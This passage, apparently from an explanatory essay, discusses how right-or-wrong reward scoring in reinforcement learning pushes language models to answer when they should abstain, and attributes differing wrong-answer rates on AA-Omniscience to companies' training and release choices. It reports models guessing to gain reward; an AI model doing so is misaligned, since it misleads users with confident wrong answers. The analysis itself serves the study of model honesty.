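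Right-or-wrong scoring gives a model a reason to answer when it should abstain, but no reason to sound sure. In the reinforcement learning experiments on mathematics, the checker compared only the final answer with the key, so "I think it's 37" and "It's certainly 37" would have earned the same point. A preference for the second wording must come from elsewhere, such as pretraining, example answers or raters who mark hedges down. Human guidelines may therefore explain more about a model's tone than about its willingness to guess.

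Shared benchmarks also can't explain the range of results on AA-Omniscience. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI compete on many of the same public tests, and all of them gain from higher accuracy. Yet one of Google's models gave a wrong answer to 4% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, and one of OpenAI's to 59%. Much of that gap must come from the companies' own decisions, which could include what they tell annotators, how they reward abstention in reinforcement learning, and which version of a model they release.
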